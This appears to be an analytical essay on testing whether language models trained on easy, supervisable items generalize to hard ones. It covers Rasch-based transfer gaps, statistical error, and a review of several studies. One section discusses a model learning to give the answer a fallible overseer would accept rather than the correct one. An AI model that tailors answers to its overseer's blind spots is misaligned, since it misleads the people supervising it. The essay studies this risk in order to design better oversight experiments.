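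### Compare training sets on the same test items

Within one test bin, every copy is tested on the same items and started from the same zero-shot score. If one copy is more accurate than another, it is more able on those items, whatever the exact shape of the curve. The experimenter should therefore keep the test bin fixed and check whether the result depends on the training bin.

Here are three possible results for a system that starts with an ability of 0, when the easy test items have a difficulty of 0 and the hard ones a difficulty of 3.

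| What happened | Training items | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of training help equally everywhere | Easy | 62.2% | 7.6% |
| | Hard | 62.2% | 7.6% |
| Each kind helps mainly at its own difficulty | Easy | 62.2% | 5.2% |
| | Hard | 52.5% | 7.6% |
| Hard training helps more everywhere | Easy | 62.2% | 7.6% |
| | Hard | 73.1% | 11.9% |

In the second case, the order of the copies reverses between the two tests. *Buy three but get only two*, a paper on analyzing two-factor experiments, discusses the difference between patterns that a curved scale can create by itself and patterns that it cannot. A curved scale cannot create a reversal by itself. If each copy had a single ability, the more able copy would do better on both tests.

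The third case shows why one test bin isn't enough. Easy training raised ability by 0.5 logits on both tests, and hard training raised it by 1. The system learned less from the easy items, but everything it learned from them carried over to the hard ones. The SGR alone, (7.6 − 4.7) / (11.9 − 4.7) or about 40%, would make this look like poor transfer. A teacher could try giving the system more easy items here, whereas in the second case that would probably be a waste of time.

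### Measure the shift in ability on easy and hard items

The following score is an original derivation from the Rasch model, not an established measure. It relies on the fact that a rise in ability from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every item, because the difficulty cancels:

$$(\theta'-b)-(\theta-b)=\theta'-\theta.$$

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses the same cancellation to compare a model's ability in two languages on translated questions.

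The experimenter estimates the shift separately in each test bin. She takes the item difficulties as known and finds the ability at which the expected number of right answers in the bin equals the actual number. She does this before and after training and subtracts. With $\delta_{\text{easy}}$ and $\delta_{\text{hard}}$ for the two shifts, the transfer gap is

$$G=\delta_{\text{hard}}-\delta_{\text{easy}}.$$

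If the system was trained on easy items, $G = 0$ means full transfer and a negative $G$ means that some of the improvement did not transfer to the hard items. In the next example, the easy test items have a difficulty of 0 and the hard ones have a difficulty of 2.

| Training items | Easy test | Hard test | $\delta_{\text{easy}}$ | $\delta_{\text{hard}}$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 50.0% | 11.9% | | | |
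| Easy | 62.2% | 15.0% | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| Mixed | 62.2% | 17.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Hard | 57.4% | 18.2% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Training on easy data raised the score by 12.2 points on the easy test and 3.1 points on the hard test, so about a quarter of the improvement seems to have carried over when measured in points. Measured in logits, the share is about half. Full transfer would have produced a score of 18.2% on the hard test.

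A nonzero gap is differential item functioning (DIF) caused by training, meaning that after training, the hard items are harder than the system's performance on the easy ones would predict. Gilbert and colleagues use nearly the same model for classroom trials. They add a question-specific effect to the program's average effect and estimate how these question-specific effects correlate with how easy the questions are. A positive correlation means that performance improved more on easier questions, which is what incomplete transfer would look like after training on easy items.

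Their model also shows why the experimenter should look at single items as well as bins. *Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials* (Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues, 2023) analyzed over seven million answers from 15 education trials. In the most extreme case, one question accounted for nearly 40% of a program's apparent effect. In a transfer test, such a question might be a near-copy of a training item.

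The gap doesn't show whether the easy or the hard items changed. In the example, ability may have risen by 0.50 while the hard items became 0.23 logits harder, or it may have risen by 0.27 while the easy items became 0.23 logits easier. Both descriptions predict the same answers. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) gives a method that recovers the true change in ability if fewer than half of the items have DIF. This can't resolve the ambiguity here, because the experimenter chooses how many easy and hard items to include and so decides which group is the majority. The method is more useful within one bin, where it limits the influence of a few odd items. The ambiguity hardly matters to the overseer, because she needs to know how much the system improved on hard items.

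### What the shifts assume

The derivation assumes that all items discriminate equally. If the hard items have a discrimination of 0.5 and the easy ones have 1, a uniform gain of 0.5 in ability raises the log-odds by 0.5 on the easy items but only 0.25 on the hard ones. This almost exactly matches the result in the table, where transfer looked half complete.

Converting accuracy directly to log-odds also assumes no guessing. On four-option questions of difficulty 3, a rise in ability from 0 to 0.5 takes accuracy from 28.6% to 30.7%, but the conversion gives a shift of 0.10 instead of 0.5. The experimenter has to account for the guessing floor when estimating ability, or use questions without answer options.

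Estimating a change in ability from the log-odds of a bin's average accuracy can give the wrong answer even when the Rasch model is true. If half the items in a bin have a difficulty of 1 and half have a difficulty of 5, the same rise in ability, from 0 to 0.5, takes average accuracy from 13.8% to 19.4%. The log-odds of those averages differ by only 0.41 instead of 0.5, so the estimate should use each item's own difficulty.

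Training can also make a system's answers more consistent without making it more able. If all its log-odds of success double, its success rate rises from 73% to 88% on items one logit below its ability and falls from 27% to 12% on items one logit above. This gain of one logit on the easy items and loss of one logit on the hard items looks like a severe failure of transfer.

The mixed-difficulty control helps account for unequal discrimination and more consistent answers, since both would affect the control copy too. Subtracting the control copy's gap from the easy-trained copy's gap gives −0.23 − (−0.05) = −0.18, the part that comes from training only on easy items. The subtraction works well only if the two copies improved by similar amounts.

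*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) reports another weakness of estimates like these. In a simulation, an item response model recovered a treatment's true effect when that effect was the same for everyone, but was substantially biased when the effect varied between people. Training runs also vary, so the experimenter should calculate the shifts separately for each seed, then average them.

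Because the transfer gap depends on all these assumptions, it is best used alongside the plain comparison of copies on the same test items. If that comparison shows a reversal and the gap is clearly negative, there is strong evidence of incomplete transfer. A gap without a reversal could still come from one of the problems above.

### When the SGR becomes unstable

A score of about 50% on 500 test items has a standard error of about 2.2 points, from the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points if the errors are independent. In the opening physics example, training on hard data raised the score by 10 points and training on easy data raised it by 7, so this standard error is a large fraction of both gains.

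Scoring the copies on the same items and taking the difference item by item reduces the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two copies' scores across items. Two copies of one system tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If $r$ is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.1 points to 1.4.

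The SGR is the ratio of two uncertain gains, so its error depends on how much hard training helped. The rows below assume a true SGR of 70% and use the usual approximation for the error of a ratio.

| Gain from easy training | Gain from hard training | Standard error of SGR, unpaired | Standard error of SGR, paired with $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 10 points | 28 | 13 |
| 2.8 points | 4 points | 70 | 31 |
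| 1.4 points | 2 points | 140 | 63 |

The errors are in percentage points of SGR. The approximation itself fails in the last row. Without pairing, hard training would appear to give no benefit or do harm in about one experiment in four, making the ratio meaningless.

Real results show the same instability. Hase and colleagues paired their test items and used five seeds. On 427 hard StrategyQA questions, which require combining facts, their SGR was 72%, with a 95% margin of error of 93 points either way. That range includes both no transfer and easy training being far better than hard training. On 603 college-level MMLU questions, the SGR was 97%, with a margin of 59 points. On 1,588 ARC questions sorted by grade, it was 96%, with a margin of only 10 points.

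Collecting more answers per item also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging several answers can reveal differences several times smaller. In the example with a transfer gap of −0.23, one answer to each of 500 items per bin gives a standard error of about 0.23, which is too large to distinguish the gap from zero. Ten independent answers per item would reduce the standard error to about 0.07. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and increase the variation between items.

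These standard errors only account for variation in the test items and the answers to them. If scores also have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, averaging five seeds leaves a standard error of 0.9 points for each trained copy. The paired difference between the easy-trained and hard-trained copies then has a standard error of about 1.9 points instead of 1.4. Clusters of related questions can increase the error further. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the clusters tripled the standard error.

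The experimenter should therefore report all three scores behind the SGR, along with the difference between the scores after hard and easy training and its confidence interval. This difference stays well defined when hard training adds little, but a difference near zero is then no evidence of transfer, because neither kind of training improved the score much.

A small enough experiment will nearly always find no significant difference between two shifts, so that result does not show that they are equal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, where the researcher decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. For a transfer gap, the limit might be 0.1 logits, and the experimenter would report full transfer only if the whole confidence interval lay between −0.1 and 0.1. The paper also compares two samples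 of answers from one unchanged model, which should show no difference. If the same check on the zero-shot system produces a transfer gap, something is wrong with the scoring.

### Add an imperfect judge

So far all the training labels have been correct, which isolates the effect of difficulty. An oversight test also needs training runs that use the physics teacher's own labels, including the wrong ones.

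Suppose she judges answers as right or wrong, with an ability of 0 and a guessing floor of 0.5. Her error rate is about 2% on answers with a judging difficulty of −3, 25% at 0 and 48% at 3. Her labels for the hardest bin are barely better than coin tosses. These are possible scores on the hard test, always marked with the correct key:

| Training | Score on hard items |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 40% |
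| Hard items, teacher's labels | 43% |
| Easy items, teacher's labels | 46% |
| Hard items, correct labels | 50% |

The last row is the ceiling, which the teacher can't reach because she doesn't have those labels. Her choice is between 43% and 46%, so she should keep to easy items. The experimenter can also train copies using several difficulty cutoffs, with the same number of items each time, to find where including harder items starts to lower the score.

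Hase and colleagues ran a simple version with random label errors, which were twice as frequent on hard items as on easy ones. On MMLU, training on easy items worked better than training on hard ones once about 10% of the easy items' labels were wrong.

Simulating the overseer's mistakes as random probably makes her oversight look better than it is, because a model can learn systematic mistakes. The best labels for this arm are therefore real verdicts from people like the overseer. An experimenter who has to simulate these verdicts should make the mistakes depend on some feature of the answers, such as a confident tone, and compare the result with that from random mistakes at the same rate.

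Training only on easy items doesn't fully remove the danger. If the teacher misjudges 2% of easy items, a training set of 160 contains only three or four where her verdict differs from the truth. The labels therefore fit "give the correct answer" and "give the answer she would accept" almost equally well, and the two rules produce substantially different answers only on hard items.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests gave overly optimistic results because their data rarely contained a feature that stood out more than the truth. In one of the harder tests they built, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. None of the techniques they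 tried was reliable across their tests, including classifiers trained on easier tasks with correct labels.

The hard test should therefore include many questions with a tempting wrong answer the teacher would accept. The experimenter can compare these questions with others of the same difficulty and count how often each copy gives the tempting answer. If easy training raises that count, the system has learned to predict the teacher's verdict, even if its average accuracy on hard questions also rises.

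## What the transfer experiments have found

The transfer experiments have produced conflicting results. Easy supervision did nearly as well as hard supervision in tests that used grade levels or similar labels and small training sets. In tests with finer difficulty scales, training helped most on items close in difficulty to the training data, and sometimes hurt performance on items further away. Results from reinforcement learning studies are also mixed. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so these results describe how those earlier models behaved.

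### From school questions to college questions

Early results were discouraging. Hase and colleagues recount earlier findings that BERT, an early language model, did worse on common-sense questions after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones. GPT-3 models did better on multi-step problems when the examples in the prompt needed more steps.

Hase and colleagues got a much more hopeful result with Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. They used seven measures of difficulty: grade level, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how much trouble four smaller models had with the question. The last one stands in for a weak supervisor. These are the main results when the model saw eight or ten worked examples in its prompt:

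| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Lowest expert rating | Highest expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Remembering, understanding | Analyzing, evaluating | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 97% | ±59 |
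| StrategyQA (combining facts) | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 |

Hase and colleagues summarize this as an SGR of 70% to 100%, but only the ARC results come close to supporting such a narrow range. Even on MMLU, the measured benefit of the easy examples is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The GSM8K result has another weakness. Llama 2 70B solved only 4.8% of all GSM8K problems zero-shot, but 56.2% after seeing eight examples of mixed difficulty. The model already had much of the skill and mostly needed to see how to lay out a solution, which an example of any difficulty can show. Much of the 79% may therefore reflect the low starting score. Hase and colleagues tested whether trivial questions in the right format would work as well, but only on MMLU and StrategyQA.

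The result was fairly consistent across training methods and model sizes. Fine-tuning on 160 examples also gave an SGR of 70% to 100% on every dataset except GSM8K, where it was lower. On MMLU, the SGR was near 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To test a larger gap, Hase and colleagues kept the college test questions but took the training examples from ARC instead of high-school MMLU. The SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. A drop in this direction is plausible, but it may be small in terms of accuracy. Examples of mixed difficulty had raised the model's MMLU score by about 8.5 points. If the gain on college questions was similar, the drop from 74% to 57% amounts to about 1.4 points of accuracy, which could easily be chance. The earlier drop, from 97% with high-school examples to 74% with eighth-grade ones, also involved a change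 of dataset, so difficulty may not be the whole cause.

Even where hard supervision works slightly better, easy supervision can be the better use of a fixed labeling budget. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, and compared training sets of equal cost, such as 40 easy questions and 20 hard ones. More often than not, training on the easy set gave the higher score on hard questions. They also assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones, which led to the 10% threshold in the previous section.

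The first ratio roughly matches the split between the 603 college and 1,143 high-school questions in the part of MMLU used. The second draws on estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of MMLU questions but at most 72% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA, a harder benchmark. Neither ratio comes from a study of people labelling questions.

Hase and colleagues could not check whether the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. If they were, a few easy examples may have prompted the models to recall hard answers they had already seen.

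### A reward model trained on easy problems

Those experiments used easy labels to train the same system that answered the hard questions. Sun and colleagues instead used easy labels to train a reward model to judge answers, which is closer to what the physics teacher would do. Her marks on school questions would train a reward model, which would then mark the system's university answers.

The experiments used MATH, a set of competition math problems with five difficulty levels. The training data included questions and solutions for levels 1 to 3, which were treated as easy, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, which were treated as hard. The models were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

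The method uses one model to write solutions, the generator, and another to judge them:

1. Fine-tune the generator on worked solutions to easy problems.
2. Train a reward model on easy problems to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. In one version of the experiment, people had labelled these steps.
3. Have the generator write many solutions to a hard problem.
4. Have the reward model score every step, and multiply the scores to get one score for each solution.
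5. Group the solutions by final answer, add up the scores in each group, and pick the answer with the highest total.

Suppose a solution has three steps, which the reward model gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 of being correct. Its score is 0.77. If the last step gets 0.2 instead, the score falls to 0.17, so one doubtful step is enough to sink a solution. Now suppose the generator writes five solutions to a hard problem:

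| Final answer | Scores of its solutions | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.70, 0.60 | 2 | 1.30 |

A plain majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15. Neither model has been given the answer to this problem or any other at its level.

Easy-to-hard transfer can work because a hard problem may consist of steps that are no harder to check than those in easy problems. The hard part may be finding the right sequence of steps, or completing a long one without a mistake. Transfer would work much less well if a hard problem depended on one step of a kind that never appears in easy problems. The method's success therefore depends on how hard the steps are to judge, which the MATH levels don't measure.

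The weighted vote did better than the plain vote, by a larger margin on the harder levels. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% on a test of 500 problems from all five levels. A generator of that size trained on easy problems reached at most 46.0% with a plain vote over 256 solutions. The smaller reward model could also improve the larger generator's results. This is encouraging for oversight, where the judge may be weaker than the system it judges.

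Weighted voting needs solutions that end in the same short answer. Proofs and research plans usually don't, so an overseer would have to pick the solution with the highest score. Sun and colleagues tried this, and it did worse than weighted voting. They suspect that the top-scoring solution among many is often one that the reward model overrates.

For comparison, they tested generators without any judge. Fine-tuning only on easy problems (levels 1 to 3) gave slightly lower scores than training on all levels, even though fewer than half of the problems in MATH are easy. With one set of training solutions, the larger generator scored 24.8% after easy training and 25.6% after training on all levels. With better solutions, the scores were 32.2% and 35.4%.

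### Few of the extra problems were hard ones

Voting leaves the generator unchanged. Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes solutions and adjusts its parameters to earn higher scores. On hard problems, the only feedback came from the reward model that had learned from easy ones. These are the results for the smaller generator with the better training solutions:

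| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all problems with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The model in the third row scored 34.0% overall, above the 33.0% of the best earlier model of this kind, which was trained on all difficulty levels. Almost all of the third-row model's improvement over the first-row model was on easy problems. The published percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, and that it solved 23 more of the easy ones and 3 more of the hard ones. A score of 16% on 262 problems has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the 1.1-point gain on hard problems is no evidence that the reward model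 improved the generator's ability to solve them.

With step labels from people, the gain on hard problems was a little larger, from 32 solved to 39. In one version of the experiment, however, the score on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. Sun and colleagues had trained the generator on problems at all levels using DPO, a method that trains it to prefer the better of two solutions, and the reward model was the only guide on the hard problems.

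The reinforcement learning also used a small amount of hard supervision. Sun and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels, and an overseer who can't mark hard problems couldn't run that check.

The voting results are therefore better evidence for easy-to-hard oversight than the reinforcement-learning results. An experiment on programming problems supports the voting results. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory problems only and used it to choose the best of 16 programs written by the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. The share of programs that passed every test rose from 3.3% to 10.7% on 300 interview-level problems, and from 0% to 3% on 100 competition problems.

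### Finer difficulty scales

These experiments all divided the items into two or three groups. Chess puzzles can be divided much more finely, because people attempt them online and each puzzle is rated from their successes and failures. Burns and colleagues used these ratings in a test of models from the GPT-4 family. Each model was given the moves of a game so far and had to produce the best next move.

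The ratings follow the Elo system, in which a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. This is the Rasch formula in different units, since 400 points equal $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 logits. Burns and colleagues give examples of an easy puzzle, rated 695, and a hard one, rated 2253. They are about nine logits apart on a scale calibrated on human players.

Fine-tuning on only the easier puzzles raised the average score, but it gave no improvement over zero-shot on the hard puzzles. The models already had considerable chess skill because their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. So even when a model knows a subject, training on easy items doesn't guarantee that it will elicit that knowledge on hard ones. Burns and colleagues also tested ordinary language tasks using a model-based measure of difficulty, but they worried that noise might have made the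 result there look better than it was.

Ding and colleagues tested transfer over a whole range of difficulties. They sorted the training items into seven bins, trained one copy of a model on each, and trained an eighth copy on a random mix of the same size. They did this for three datasets:

- **Competition mathematics.** The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, with about 425 training problems per bin. The difficulties came from an item response model fitted to students' results.
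- **Grade-school word problems.** The model was again GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the difficulties came from language models' results.
- **Chess puzzles.** The model was a small GPT-2 that had learned from records of real games. The difficulties came from Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo.

Each result is the difference between a copy's score and the score of the copy that trained on the mix. On all three datasets, the best results formed a "generalization ridge" where training and test difficulty matched. The ridge was widest for chess, so training carried over to a wider range of difficulties there. On both mathematics datasets, the copies that trained on harder problems generalized much worse than the mixed copy.

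A negative result means that a copy did worse than the one trained on the mix, but it may still have improved on its zero-shot score. Ding and colleagues therefore show that matched training was better, but they don't show that easy training was useless on hard problems. They trained only one copy on the mix, and their plots smooth the results between bins, so the exact shape of the ridge is uncertain. But an error in that copy's score at one test difficulty would shift all seven results there equally, so it can't create a ridge.

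### Ten bins and seven models

Kordi and colleagues ran the most detailed test with an item response scale. They divided each of six datasets into ten bins by Rasch difficulty. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Each result is the change from the model's zero-shot score on the same test bin.

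Gains were largest close to the training difficulty and shrank as the gap grew. At large gaps, scores sometimes fell below zero-shot. The details varied by dataset for the main model, Qwen2.5 14B:

- On MMLU-Pro, which tests professional knowledge, training on the easiest bin helped on the neighboring bins, but the benefit faded quickly from about the sixth bin upward.
- On BBH, a set of mixed reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easier ones.
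- On GSM8K, training carried over moderately well between difficulties. The Llama models showed no transfer for most of the bins.
- On ARC, scores hardly changed, whatever the training and test difficulty.

The ARC result is weak evidence against transfer. If no training set improves the model much, there is little improvement to carry over. A score for training and testing at the same difficulty would show whether this is the case, but Kordi and colleagues don't have one.

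The bins also differed greatly in size between datasets, which affects both how much a model could learn and how precise its score is:

| Dataset | Items per bin | Standard error of a score near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,203 | 1.4 points |
| BBH | 525 | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K and MATH | 132 each | 4.4 points |
| ARC | 117 | 4.6 points |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 76 | 5.7 points |

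A change in score on the same items is usually more precise than this, but a change of a few points in one small bin is still hard to interpret. Kordi and colleagues left two datasets out of the main results because their bins had fewer than 55 items and the models didn't seem to learn from them. MuSR's bins, with 76 items each, are not much larger. They also trained each model only once per bin, with one random seed, so every result includes chance differences between training runs.

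Repetition partly makes up for this. The same pattern appeared in seven models and on several datasets, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. MMLU-Pro has large enough bins that its results are convincing by themselves.

The falls below zero-shot are harder to attribute to difficulty. Kordi and colleagues had no copy trained on a random mix, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning of any kind. Their limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer may also have contributed. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters wrote nearly 400 tokens on average for level 5 problems in MATH, the only level Kordi and colleagues used from that dataset. If the limit applied to those problems, it would have cut off many solutions before the answer, and training that changed the length of a model's solutions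 would also have changed its score.

Still, each study makes up for a weakness in the other. Ding and colleagues had the mixed-difficulty control, and Kordi and colleagues had more models and datasets. Both found that the best training difficulty depends on the test difficulty, a pattern that the shape of the accuracy curve alone can't produce.

### Reinforcement learning on hard examples

Ding et al. and Kordi et al. trained their models to imitate correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find correct answers by itself, so it may learn nothing from an item that is too easy or too hard.

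This is clearest in GRPO, the method in the next three studies. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward $r$. The training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose the model writes eight answers and each has a probability $p$ of being right. The chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

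$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, but only 8% when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. The most useful training items are therefore those the model sometimes solves.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, sampled five answers per problem from GSM8K's training set to see how often each model solved it. They then trained copies on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth or a random tenth of the problems. These are the gains on the full GSM8K test set, in percentage points:

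| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems always gave the best results, but it beat training on a random selection by only 1 to 5 points. The larger effect was that training on the easiest problems worked poorly for three of the four models. For Qwen3-4B, only 4% of training steps on the easiest problems had a mix of right and wrong answers, compared with 34% on the hardest. Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker to begin with, still made mistakes on its easiest problems. It had mixed results in 21% of steps on them and learned nearly as much from them as from the hardest.

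The size of these gains suggests that the models learned more than mathematics. A gain of 39.4 points means that Qwen3-14B started at about 60% or lower. Yet *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, an older and much smaller model, scored 83% on GSM8K before any further training. Qwen3-14B therefore probably learned, in part, to state its answer in the form that the checker accepted.

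The study by Pikus and colleagues also does not directly test easy-to-hard generalization, because GSM8K's test set mixes difficulties. Their one test on much harder problems gave Qwen3-4B eight attempts at each of 15 questions from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model solved five questions before training, five after training on easy problems and six after training on hard ones, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

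### Testing each training level separately

Chen, Zhang and colleagues did report results by level. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels, ranging from applying a basic rule to reasoning from first principles. They then trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on one level at a time.

They conclude that training on hard problems transfers well to easy ones but not the reverse. One of their main examples is that the larger model scored 94.5% on level 1 after training on level 5, but only 52% on level 5 after training on level 1. These scores are on different test questions, and before training the model had already scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52% on level 5. Training on level 5 therefore lowered its level 1 score by one point, and training on level 1 left its level 5 score unchanged. The gap between 94.5% and 52% reflects the greater difficulty of level 5 problems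 and is not evidence that training transfers better from hard to easy.

A fair comparison keeps the test level fixed. Chen and colleagues tested on two sets of level 5 problems. The first was the level 5 training set, which is new to every copy except the one trained on it. The second was a smaller, separate test. The steps between the published scores suggest that the first set had about 200 problems and the second about 40.

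| Training | Larger model, 200 problems | Larger model, 40 problems | Smaller model, 200 problems | Smaller model, 40 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 22.5% |
| Level 1 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 32.5% |
| Level 3 | 56.5% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Level 4 | 57.0% | 55.0% | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 5 | Trained on these | 52.5% | Trained on these | 47.5% |

Training on higher levels generally gave better results on level 5. For the smaller model on the 40-problem test, the SGR for level 1 training is (32.5 − 22.5) / (47.5 − 22.5), or 40%. For the larger model it is 0%, but level 5 training improved that model's score by only one question.

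The smaller model's results also conflict. Level 1 training raised its score by 10 points on one set of level 5 problems and lowered it by 2.5 points on the other. Its scores on the two sets differed by 21 points even before training. Chen and colleagues used accuracy on the 40-problem test and its counterparts at other levels to choose which saved version of each copy to report, which tends to inflate the trained copies' scores. Their data are consistent with an advantage for hard training but are too noisy to establish its size.

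### Small models that learn more without hard problems

Yadav and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with even smaller models. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems from either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels, then tested them on all five.

| Parameters | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
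| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The mid-sized model did better after easy-only training even on the hard problems, scoring 29.0% instead of 24.9% on level 4 and 14.9% instead of 12.5% on level 5. The largest model also did slightly better on level 4, at 38.1% instead of 36.7%.

The easy set was smaller and took only about 45% of the training steps. To test whether shorter training explained its advantage, Yadav and colleagues trained the middle model on a random selection of the same size from all levels. It did even worse than when trained on the full set.

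Yadav and colleagues attribute the result to small models almost never solving the hardest problems. Those problems then rarely produce a useful reward, and the occasional lucky success adds noise. This explanation fits how GRPO works and doesn't contradict Pikus and colleagues, whose "hard" problems were grade-school ones that their models could often learn to solve. Yadav and colleagues expect the result to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

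Two of the models did better when trained on an even easier dataset. Yadav and colleagues trained copies of the models on GSM8K and tested them on the MATH problems with numerical answers. The middle model scored 44.6%, compared with 39.4% after training on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, and the largest scored 54.1%, compared with 50.4%. The smallest did worse, scoring 16.3% compared with 22.1%.

These results don't give an SGR, because Yadav and colleagues trained no copy on hard problems alone. Their comparison is still practical for the physics teacher, who could add university questions to the school questions she already uses. If her system can hardly ever solve the university questions, adding them might do harm even if an answer key made every reward correct.

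### The studies side by side

| Study | Difficulty measure | Baseline | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Six human measures, such as grade level, and one based on smaller models | Zero-shot score | Easy examples recover 70–100% of the gain from hard ones, with wide margins outside ARC |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Elo ratings from human players | Zero-shot score | Training on easy puzzles raises the average score but gives no improvement on hard puzzles |
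| Sun and colleagues | MATH levels | Majority vote, or the generator before reinforcement learning | A reward model trained on easy problems improves the choice among solutions to hard ones, but reinforcement learning with it adds little on hard problems |
| Ding and colleagues | Item response theory or Glicko-2, from human or model results | Training on a random mix | Training works best at matching difficulty |
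| Kordi and colleagues | Rasch difficulty for thousands of models | Zero-shot score | Gains shrink with the difficulty gap and sometimes become losses |
| Pikus and colleagues | The trained model's own success rate | Score before training | The hardest tenth gives the largest gains on a mixed test |
| Chen and colleagues | Levels assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Score before training | Harder training tends to help more on the hardest level, but the results are noisy |
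| Yadav and colleagues | MATH levels | Training on all levels | Small models do as well or better without the hard problems |

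## How far the verdict depends on the difficulty measure

Kordi and colleagues give three reasons why earlier studies may have overestimated transfer between difficulty levels. Most of those studies sorted items by human labels, which don't separate items that are easy for models from items that are hard for them. They also used two or three difficulty groups instead of ten, and fewer benchmarks. If the first reason is right, sorting the same items differently could be enough to turn a hopeful result into a discouraging one. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the two main studies differ in much more than their labels.

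### Two studies with different questions

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty measure | Six human measures, one from smaller models | Rasch difficulty from thousands of models |
| Difficulty groups | Two or three | Ten |
| Main model | Llama 2 70B, pretrained only | Qwen2.5 14B, already trained to follow instructions |
| Training method | Examples in the prompt, a simple classifier, or fine-tuning of a few added parameters | Fine-tuning of all parameters, five passes over one bin |
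| Training items | 8 to 160 | 76 to 1,203 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 1 |
| Main comparison | Easy training against hard training | Training against no training |

The last row matters most. If easy training adds 1 point and hard training also adds 1 point, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) is 100%, but the gain is negligible. The two comparisons can even rank two systems in opposite orders:

| | Zero-shot | After easy training | After hard training | Gain from easy training | SGR |
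|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 81% | 81% | 1 point | 100% |
| System B | 40% | 46% | 52% | 6 points | 50% |

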